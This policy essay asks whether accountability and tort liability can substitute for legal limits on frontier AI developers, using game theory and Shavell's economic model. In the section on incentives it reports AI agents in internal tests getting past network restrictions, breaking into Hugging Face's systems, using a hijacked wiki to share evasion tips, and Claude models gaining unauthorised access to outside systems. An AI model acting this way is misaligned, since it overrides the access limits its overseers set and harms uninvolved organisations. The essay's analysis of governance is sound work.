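# Whether public accountability of AI developers can substitute for limits on what they may build

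## What accountability and limits are, and what substitution would require

Public accountability means that AI developers must explain their conduct to regulators, courts, customers or the public, and may face consequences if the explanation falls short. A legal limit applies before a developer acts, and restricts what it may train, use or release, however good its explanation might be. Banks and drug makers are subject to both, but people disagree about whether AI developers need both.

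The dispute is sharpest over frontier developers, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that train the most capable models. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the writer Greg Beato want "permissionless innovation" for AI, in which developers should not have to seek approval before they deploy a system and accountability should keep the results beneficial. Andrew Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, considers this far too lenient for a technology with lives at stake. Kun places Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors at the opposite extreme because they hold that nobody should build fully autonomous AI agents, which would leave no such agents for developers to be accountable for.

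### The parts of accountability

Writers on AI use "accountability" to mean very different things. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2021) found that some mean roughly that a system is morally justifiable to everyone concerned, while others mean only that engineers can trace how it performed. A narrower definition, from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is easier to apply because an observer can check whether each element is present. Bovens describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum" in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

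Applied to AI, accountability has five parts. The agent is the developer. The forum is whoever the developer must answer to, which may be a regulator, a court, a customer, an investor or an electorate. The forum needs a standard to judge by, which Bovens only implies with the word "judgement". *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, makes the standard explicit by defining accountability as a right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they met them, and impose sanctions if they did not. The developer must give an account of what it did and why. Finally, some consequence must be possible.

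An audit that Kun describes had all five. In 2020 outside researchers examined pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants for employers, and the company passed. Pymetrics was the agent and the researchers were the forum. They took their standard from US federal guidelines of 1978, under which a hiring procedure counts as harmful if it selects any group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. Pymetrics gave its account by opening its code to the auditors and having its staff help them through it. The consequence was that the researchers would publish their findings, after giving the company 30 days to deal with anything bad.

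Without an account, the other parts of accountability are hard to use. The Houston school district evaluated its teachers with a proprietary algorithm that neither the teachers nor the district could inspect, even though teachers could lose their jobs over poor scores. The teachers won in court, but only about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm.

Without consequences, only answerability remains, which is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who has no power to act on the answer. Scholars have disagreed over whether that is enough to count as accountability. Bovens thinks it is not, because the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates accountability from the "non-committal provision of information". Bovens still prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman with no power to fine anyone can obtain redress,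 and bad publicity alone can end a career. Transparency also falls short on this definition, since a company can publish a document that no particular forum has to scrutinise.

The distinction matters for reforms that rely on better record-keeping. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want frontier developers to attach a named person to every consequential decision. They accept that such a record provides only answerability unless a bad decision can lead to correction, institutional change or a sanction.

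### Who may demand an account

A company can be fully accountable to one party and hardly at all to another. Lechterman illustrates this with the World Bank, an example taken from Grant and Keohane. The Bank answers closely to the governments that authorise it, but the people its decisions affect have little power over it. Grant and Keohane trace the dispute over the Bank to two ideas about who is entitled to judge power-holders. On a "delegation" view, it is those who entrusted them with power, while on a "participation" view, it is those who bear the effects. The Bank's officials and its critics can therefore both be right about its accountability, because they mean different things by it.

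AI developers are in a similar position. Their managers answer to a board, and the board answers to the shareholders who supplied the money. Someone whose savings are stolen by a thief using a model has no place in that chain. Grant and Keohane add that no body representing the wider public ever delegated power to multinational firms, so anyone who looks for accountability only where power was delegated will overlook these firms' lack of accountability to the public.

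Hoffman and Beato's proposal, as Kun reconstructs it, makes customers the forum. A company releases a product, hears what customers think, and changes it to keep them. Kun likens this to a king who tells the barons of 1215 to move out of England if they think he plunders too much. The comparison is a little unfair to the proposal, since losing business is a real consequence and satisfies Bovens's definition. But people who never used the product can't impose that consequence, because they have no business to withdraw.

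Courts are open to more people. US tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, and under it a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk of physical injury or property damage, whether or not they have a contract with it (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*).

### Kinds of limit

A substantive limit is a legal rule on what a developer may train, use or release, as distinct from a rule on what it must report or pay for afterwards. There are four main kinds:

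- A prohibition forbids a practice outright, as the EU's AI Act does with certain systems that rank people socially.
- Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it. OpenAI itself called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank.
- A capability or computing threshold bars a model, or makes it subject to permission, once it can do some specified dangerous thing or once its training has used more than a set amount of computation.
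- A cap on pace restricts how fast capabilities may grow, for instance by making the next training run wait until reviewers have finished with the previous model.

The numerical thresholds now in force mostly determine who must assess risks and report. The EU applies its heaviest duties to models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Neither law forbids training a model above its computing threshold. The thresholds would become substantive limits only if crossing them were unlawful or required permission.

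Licensing resembles accountability because an applicant has to explain itself to an authority, and Bovens counts a forum's power to block a decision among the possible consequences of accountability. Grant and Keohane use timing to distinguish checks on power from accountability. A US president's veto is a check because it stops a bill before it becomes law, whereas impeachment is a form of accountability because it judges what an official has already done. By that reasoning, a licence is a limit, because a refusal stops the conduct before it happens.

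Bovens treats both laws and accountability as forms of control. In practice, limits depend on accountability, because someone has to find out whether a company broke the rule and penalize it if it did. Hardly anyone proposes limits without accountability, so the contested proposal is to rely on accountability alone.

### The substitution test

Accountability substitutes for a limit if developers, expecting to answer later for what they do, act at least as safely as the limit would require, at no greater cost.

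In a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers at a company are assessing a powerful model and prompt it to create a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages property on millions of machines. Suppose a law had allowed such tests only on computers with no outside connection. Even without that law, a company that foresaw the lawsuits might have isolated its computers just as thoroughly, or dropped the test. Accountability would then have substituted for the limit. If the company instead skimped on containment and later compensated every owner, the victims would benefit greatly, but accountability would have failed as a substitute, because substitution depends on what the company did before the worm escaped.

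So accountability has to restrain developers through their expectation of having to answer. Bovens agrees with Grant and Keohane that although accountability operates after the fact, people who anticipate a bad judgement adjust their conduct beforehand. Kun regards this adjustment as the whole purpose of accountability, and reward and punishment as merely the means. The expectation can also fail at any of the five parts. A developer may think that no forum will connect it to the harm, or that it will go bankrupt before it has to pay.

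The costs include the developer's spending on precautions, courts and inspectors, and the useful work that a rule or the fear of a lawsuit prevents. Lechterman gives a reason to take the lost benefits seriously. Car crashes kill about 36,000 people a year in the United States, and the people self-driving cars would have saved have a strong complaint against a rule that delays those cars.

Accountability could substitute for some limits but not others. The prospect of a bad audit may be enough to keep a hiring tool within the 80 per cent rule, but that is little evidence that the prospect of a lawsuit would stop a company from releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

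### Where the standard comes from

Developers can adjust to a future judgement only if they have some idea of the standard behind it. Lechterman argues that accountability cannot supply that standard. Holding people accountable means comparing their conduct with an existing standard, which shows whether they complied but not whether the standard was good. Functionaries who faithfully serve a genocidal regime are accountable in many respects, as are engineers whose superiors want profit at any social cost. Lechterman concludes that accountability mainly serves to verify compliance with principles that people have settled by other means.

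Older technologies often have settled norms. The victims of a chemical plant disaster, for example, can appeal to pollution levels set in regulations and to established negligence law. The norms for AI are still in dispute, and a 2019 count found 84 separate initiatives to state ethical principles for it. Lechterman thinks having so many standards can reduce accountability, because a company may pick whichever one burdens it least.

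If this is right, accountability cannot replace limits entirely, because limits, or something much like them, provide the standards that accountability enforces. The pymetrics audit fits this argument well, since the auditors used a numerical standard from federal guidelines and did not have to decide what fair hiring was. California's law on frontier models fits less well, because it requires each developer to write and publish its own safety framework, so the company under scrutiny drafts much of the standard.

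Lechterman does not recommend sweeping limits. He argues that bans on whole fields of AI would stop harmless uses along with dangerous ones and may fail if rivals continue in secret, though he allows that narrow bans can be warranted. He also grants that people already agree about basic rights and obvious harms, so accountability can discourage egregious wrongdoing before anyone has settled the harder questions. The explanations companies give can also help regulators write better standards later.

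Those who would rely on accountability can reply that it produces standards through the duty of care, a general legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Nobody has to list the steps in advance. Under the law of negligence, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts decide what care was reasonable by looking at precedent, expert opinion, industry practice and relevant statutes. Companies learn a little more from each judgment about what care is expected. Bovens observes that norms are adjusted through accountability, and the political scientist Olsen's definition of accountability, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes formulating standards as well as applying them.

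Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examines how negligence law could apply to AI. The duty of care is broad enough to cover a model that a company uses only internally, or one that is stolen because the company guarded it poorly. But it has gaps, which courts could fill. For example, if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, existing negligence law will generally offer no remedy, because it rarely covers purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. There is some precedent for this. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outside party, over a dissent on the ground that orthodox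 doctrine ruled it out.

Legislatures can write an open-ended duty into a statute and let courts and regulators decide what it requires. According to Lawfare, California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to adopt protocols embodying a duty of reasonable care against critical harms.

The reply succeeds against the strong form of Lechterman's claim, because case law plainly does create standards. But courts need cases to create them, and Van der Merwe and colleagues note that parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before judgment, and that a final judgment can take several years or even decades. There is no single federal standard of care for AI, and Corporate Compliance Insights expected in 2026 that courts would piece one together from various sources, including legislation. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful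 evidence of negligence, so the duty of care is clearest where legislatures have already set rules.

Courts can learn from small harms that come early and often, but if the first serious case is a catastrophe, they will set the standard of care too late for it to have guided anyone. Ramakrishnan defends negligence against stricter forms of liability, but still judges liability alone "inadequate" for frontier AI and calls for regulation in advance.

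### The law in December 2026

Existing law on frontier AI mainly requires disclosure. California and New York require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, Illinois has approved a similar law, and the EU also requires developers to evaluate models and reduce their risks. California penalises a failure to report but creates no new liability for harm that AI causes, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out, so that harm is left to older law. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, but federal officials exercise informal control over releases. They have used voluntary testing agreements and, in June 2026, an export-control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked non-citizens' access to two Anthropic models.

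## Why developers' incentives differ from the interests of the people affected

Few laws restrict what frontier developers may build, so a lot depends on what they choose to do. Economists treat this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully observe. For example, a homeowner who hires a builder can't see the wiring behind the plaster.

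Frontier AI involves a chain of such relationships. The public relies on the government for protection, the government relies on each company's board to keep the company within the law, the board relies on the executives, and the executives rely on researchers to tell them what a model can do. The link between the government and the board is the weakest, because the government does not choose the board, whereas voters can dismiss a government and a board can dismiss a chief executive. Better discipline inside the company would not change that, because executives who served their shareholders perfectly would still protect the public only as far as the shareholders' profits required.

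Four things put developers' interests in conflict with the public's: harm to people who are not customers, knowledge that only the developer has, competition, and money already committed. A remedy for one may not fix the others.

### Four causes of the conflict

A developer that skimps on containment keeps everything it saves, while people outside the transaction bear most of the loss, which economists call an externality. This would be true even if there were only one developer. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that no human directed the individual steps. Hugging Face had no part in the tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei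 (2026), accepts that the economic damage was minimal but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The people at risk also know much less than the developer. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, but researchers later found that it had kept quiet about an earlier incident, so regulators and customers could not ask about it. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips on evading restrictions.

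Even the developer may not know what has happened until it investigates. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Searches like this are expensive, and a company that expects to be penalised for whatever it finds has a reason to search less.

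Competition discourages caution. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Governments face a similar problem with each other. Amodei wants American companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead over Chinese developers, because he thinks a longer delay would let projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead.

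Developers' spending commitments also give them a reason to release models quickly. In the eleven months to August 2026, Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion, according to an estimate from The Information cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues. Many of these agreements commit Anthropic to payments years ahead. A company should in theory ignore money it has already spent, but it still has to make these payments, and Anthropic will need revenue to do so whether or not its next model is safe to release. The commitments therefore make every month of delay more expensive. Quartz reported that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap". Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and say that investors' capital will not let the companies slow down, but that is too strong, since both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed releases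 later in the year.

### A race between two developers

Competition can make companies rush even when they would all earn more if they were all careful. Suppose developers A and B each have a new model and must decide whether to finish testing it or rush it out. If both finish testing, each earns 6. If only one rushes, it earns 9 by reaching customers first, and its rival earns 2. If both rush, neither gets ahead and each earns 4. Each developer that rushes also causes outsiders a loss of 10.

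| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 6, B 6, outsiders 0 | A 2, B 9, outsiders −10 |
| **A rushes** | A 9, B 2, outsiders −10 | A 4, B 4, outsiders −20 |

A earns more by rushing, whatever B does. If B is careful, A earns 9 by rushing instead of 6, and if B rushes, A earns 4 instead of 2. B faces the same choice, so both rush and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Including outsiders' losses, the total is −12 when both rush, compared with +12 when both are careful.

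In this example, a binding agreement between A and B to be careful would benefit both developers and the public. But if each developer earned 7 when both rushed, perhaps because faster releases enlarged the whole market, neither would want the agreement, and outsiders would still lose 20. Developers can end a race by agreement, but they have no reason to do so when they all profit from it.

An expected penalty above 3 would make care the better option for A whatever B does, because rushing gains A 3 if B is careful and only 2 if B rushes. An expected penalty between 2 and 3 would restrain one developer but not both, because a developer would still gain by rushing against a careful rival.

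The expected penalty is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a regulator catches only one rusher in five, the penalty must exceed 15 for the expected penalty to exceed 3. Making the rusher compensate outsiders in full for the harm of 10 would not be enough, because the expected penalty would be only 2.

Real developers compete repeatedly, which gives them another reason to be careful. Suppose A and B both start out careful, and each will rush in every later round if the other rushes once. A developer that rushes first gains 3 in that round and loses 2 in every later one. With these numbers, each developer does better by staying careful as long as it values the next round at least 60 per cent as much as the present one.

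Two features of frontier AI weaken that argument. A developer can't punish a rival for rushing unless it can see what the rival is doing, which is partly why Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in every frontier company. Later rounds may also seem unimportant to a company that expects AI systems to build their own successors, since it may think the first company to build such systems will win for good.

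### What insiders said in 2026

People inside the companies described much the same predicament in 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped, which is how developer A reasons in the example. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

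Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, a personal estimate that nobody can check. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His reply does not fit well with sceptics' long-standing suspicion that AI companies talk up the dangers to make their products seem powerful, because saying that Anthropic has no plan does little for its image.

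Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon's announcement. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because the Hugging Face incident showed what badly aligned agents might do. He also wrote that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". Anthropic would take the first step of his plan, the embedded evaluators, by itself. Limiting the pace of progress would require other companies to join, and Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

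Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the other leaders answered within hours. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This is useful evidence about investors' influence, because Altman was at least postponing a very large sale of shares.

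Words of agreement are weaker evidence, because a developer gives up little by saying them. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were only a bid for rules that suited them. But this is a poor test of sincerity because, as the two-developer example shows, a developer could honestly want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone.

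Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to list its shares, while telling investors of a potential $30 trillion market. An agreed slowdown might suit the leading company very well, since it could preserve its lead.

By November the doubts had spread to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who describe debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and employees at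 several companies thought that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

These sources are anonymous, and "many" gives no exact count. But if they are right, there is also a principal-agent problem inside the companies, between executives and the researchers who know the models best. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

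### How companies kept their voluntary promises

An optimist could answer that companies have publicly promised to be careful and have reputations to protect. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting on safety, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

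Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for published evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

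A company could score zero without breaking its word, because for most of the commitments the companies had never promised to publish anything. They may also have had good security reasons for not describing how they protect their model weights, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. More encouragingly, the six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes most of the leading American developers.

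However, the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its promises. A company risks little of its reputation by breaking a promise that nobody can check. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the promises had changed what companies did, since a company might have done the same things without them.

Companies later made more detailed promises in their own safety frameworks. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counted 12 companies that published one in 2025, but found that implementation could be mixed. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in AI training in 2023, released an expert panel's ratings of eight companies. Cumming (2025) reported the result under the title *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

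The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July. No company received more than a B− for its safety framework or a D+ for its approach to existential risk. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. These grades are weaker evidence than a count of documented actions because they rest on the panel's judgement and the institute has taken a side in the debate.

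The reviewers' most important finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel called this "moving the goalposts".

A company can easily change such a promise. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a voluntary framework, and new versions took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. The company publishes a marked-up copy of each version showing what has changed, and a revision may tighten the policy as well as loosen it. But the company doesn't need any outsider's approval to change a voluntary policy.

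The two-developer example would predict this retreat. A developer that promises to pause whatever its rivals do is promising to accept a payoff of 2 when rushing would bring 4. Keeping the promise requires no sacrifice while the danger threshold is far away, but a large one once the threshold is close and the promise begins to matter. There may be more innocent explanations, such as companies learning that they had set their early thresholds badly. Either way, the public could not rely on the original promise.

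### Where the interests do align

Some industry leaders think the existing incentives are good enough. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that every developer already has an incentive to train its models safely and faces "significant liability" for harm. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers use, said market forces were already at work and no new laws were needed.

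Customers give developers some incentive to build reliable AI agents. A business that lets an agent handle its files or payments will lose money if the agent ignores instructions, so it will pay more for one that follows them. People who don't use the agent benefit from the same improvement. But customers reward only the care they can notice. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal training and tests, when there were no customers to complain.

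Employees are better placed than customers to influence a company because they can see inside it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how Anthropic uses recruits to start what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates do. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

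Amodei is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures, so it is hard to know how strong the effect is. The mechanism is plausible, though, because good researchers are scarce and a developer cannot easily fool them about its own work. Coxon's resignation also showed how much attention one employee can attract, as his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). But Amodei still considers the race to the bottom "very real" and proposes legislation.

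The best evidence for the optimists is that companies have given up sales. In September OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Purely profit-seeking developers in the two-developer example would not hold back a model unless they expected to lose more by releasing it.

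But each company decided for itself when to hold back, and can stop holding back whenever it chooses. Anthropic did not yet have a settled policy on how fast to develop AI. In October it planned to produce one by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Loss of reputation can therefore replace part of a penalty. Suppose a developer that rushes loses customers and recruits worth 1 on average. The expected penalty then has to exceed 2 instead of 3 to deter rushing, and with a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty itself has to exceed 10 instead of 15. The developer would be careful without any penalty only if the loss of reputation were worth more than 3.

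## When liability for harm can match a safety rule: the economic model

The penalties in the two-developer example were arbitrary, but lawsuits tie the penalty to the harm. A simple economic argument suggests this could make safety rules unnecessary, because a developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has as much reason to prevent it as the public does, and can choose the cheapest way to do so. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, works out when that argument holds. Since the model's journal publication in 1984, economists have mostly amended it rather than replaced it.

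### Shavell's model

Shavell imagines many parties, each of which can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. Suppose they are AI developers. Let x be a developer's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Each extra dollar of care reduces the probability by less than the dollar before. Society wants the level of care that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

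x + p(x)h

At that level, one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by one dollar. Developers that could do more harm should therefore spend more on it.

A developer facing lawsuits has less at stake. Victims may not sue, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to its source, so let q be the probability that they do. The developer also cannot pay more than its assets, y. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the harm it may cause. The developer therefore minimises

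x + p(x) q min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the harm or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller. Unless a lawsuit is certain and the assets cover the harm, the developer spends too little on care. It spends more as the possible harm grows, but only until the harm equals its assets. Beyond that point, additional harm costs it nothing.

In Shavell's model, every developer must meet the regulator's standard of care to operate, whether or not victims would sue or the developer could pay. But the regulator knows only the average risk developers pose and cannot tell them apart, so the best it can do is set one standard for all of them, suited to a developer of average risk. That standard demands more care than is worthwhile from safer developers and too little from more dangerous ones.

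### A worked example

Suppose a developer that spends x billion dollars on care has a probability p(x) = 0.1e⁻ˣ of causing a disaster. If it spends nothing, the chance is 10 per cent, and each additional billion cuts the chance by about 63 per cent. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the best level of care is $4.6 billion, which leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster. Now suppose the developer has assets of $100 billion and victims have an even chance of bringing a successful suit. The developer then expects a disaster to cost it $50 billion instead of $1 trillion, so it spends only $1.6 billion on care and leaves a 2 per cent chance of disaster, which is twenty times as high.

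A regulator who knew how much harm this developer could do could require a care level of 4.6. To show the effect of the regulator not knowing, suppose there are two developers, one able to do 100 of harm and the other 1,900, so the average is still 1,000. The table gives the cost of care plus the expected harm.

| | Safer developer (h = 100) | More dangerous developer (h = 1,900) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
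| Best possible care | 3.3 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| One standard for both | 4.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Lawsuits, q = 0.5 and y = 100 | 3.6 | 39.6 | 21.6 |
| Lawsuits, certain suit and sufficient assets | 3.3 | 6.2 | 4.8 |

The uniform standard of 4.6 makes the safer developer spend twice as much as it should and lets the more dangerous one spend 0.6 too little. The resulting losses are fairly small. Under weak liability both developers spend 1.6, and nearly all the loss comes from the more dangerous one, which has a 2 per cent chance of causing 1,900 of harm, or an expected cost of 38. When victims are certain to sue and developers can pay, liability works better than the standard because each developer acts on what it knows about its own danger.

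Liability can be far from perfect and still work better than a crude standard. In this example, if victims are certain to sue, it does so once each developer has assets of about 470, a quarter of the worst possible harm. If the chance of a suit is only 50 per cent, each developer needs about 1,040. Shavell's own example concerns ordinary accidents, with harms spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. Liability was better than the standard when each party had $70,000 and faced a 65 per cent chance of suit, but worse when each had $60,000 and faced a 50 per cent chance.

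### Using both, and when that adds nothing

A legislature can require developers to meet a standard and also make them pay for harm. Shavell shows that this is usually better than either method alone, and that the standard should then be lower than it would be without liability.

Suppose both developers have assets of 1,900 but victims still have only a 50% chance of suing. The standard alone gives an average cost of 5.6, and liability alone gives 5.1. With both, the regulator can lower the standard to 2.3, the level that suits the safer developer, because the fear of lawsuits already makes the more dangerous one spend almost 4.6. The average cost falls to 4.9.

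The exception is when liability gives developers very little incentive to take care. If each has assets of 100, the threat of an uncertain lawsuit leads them to take a care level of only 1.6. If the regulator lowered the standard below 4.6, they would take less care. With the standard at 4.6, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't lead them to take any more care, so it prevents no additional disasters, though lawsuits might still compensate some of the victims.

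The model so far assumes that every developer knows how much harm it could do. Shavell also considers a case in which part of the harm depends on something that the regulator alone knows and cannot easily explain to the parties. If the parties underestimate the harm, they take too little care even when they are certain to pay for it. In the worked example, a developer that could do 1,000 of harm but believes it could do only 100 would spend 2.3 and leave a 1 per cent chance of disaster, ten times the best level. Overestimates can make up for weak liability, and in one of Shavell's examples they are so large that the best standard is zero.

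### The four determinants and frontier AI

In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each method costs to administer. Shavell tentatively suggests that existing law is roughly consistent with these factors. Someone cutting down a tree next to a neighbour's garage knows more about the danger than any official, can probably pay for the damage, and cannot easily escape suit, so the law relies on lawsuits. Dams and nuclear plants can do more damage than their owners could pay for, and the law regulates them closely.

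The best argument for relying on liability for frontier AI is based on developers' knowledge. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, observes that leading AI companies generally have more technical expertise than regulators, and that a rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. But frontier developers know much less about their models than a tree's owner knows about the tree. Ramakrishnan points out that nobody yet has a good understanding of the risk that models will evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Government specialists may also know more than developers about some dangers, such as what a would-be poisoner still lacks.

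Liability can also discourage developers from learning more about their systems' risks. A record of safety tests may help a company show that it was careful, but Ramakrishnan notes that it also gives the victims' lawyers evidence that the system caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk. That evidence can expose the company to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as a punishment. Shavell's economic model does not include this effect because it treats each party's knowledge as fixed.

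The best argument against relying on liability is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Friedman notes that estimates put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and that someone might use AI to release a worse virus. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) discusses an example from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which a cyberattack using an Anthropic model does $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion. Even $800 billion overstates what the company could pay, because its shares would be worth far less after the attack. Insurance could cover some of the shortfall, but state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

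There is good evidence that the judgment-proof problem affects behaviour in practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites studies of environmental liability that found strong signs of it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for frontier AI, accepts in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to avoid doing more harm. Ramakrishnan adds that such a company may take bigger risks, because a great success might save it and a second disaster would cost it little.

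The case for liability is much stronger for smaller harms. Frontier developers can easily afford to compensate the victims of a chatbot's bad advice, or of a breach like the one at Hugging Face. For larger harms, Friedman proposes that if one frontier company caused a catastrophe it could not pay for, the others would have to cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each was. This would give rivals a reason to watch each other and share safety techniques. But the industry's combined assets would still limit what victims could collect, and a harm on the scale of Covid-19 might exceed them.

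Shavell's formula describes strict liability, but Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law works better when damages could bankrupt the developer. Suppose a developer worth less than a trillion dollars can release a model in two ways. The safer way carries a 1 per cent chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent chance of causing five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release improves its chances of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care and so owes nothing.

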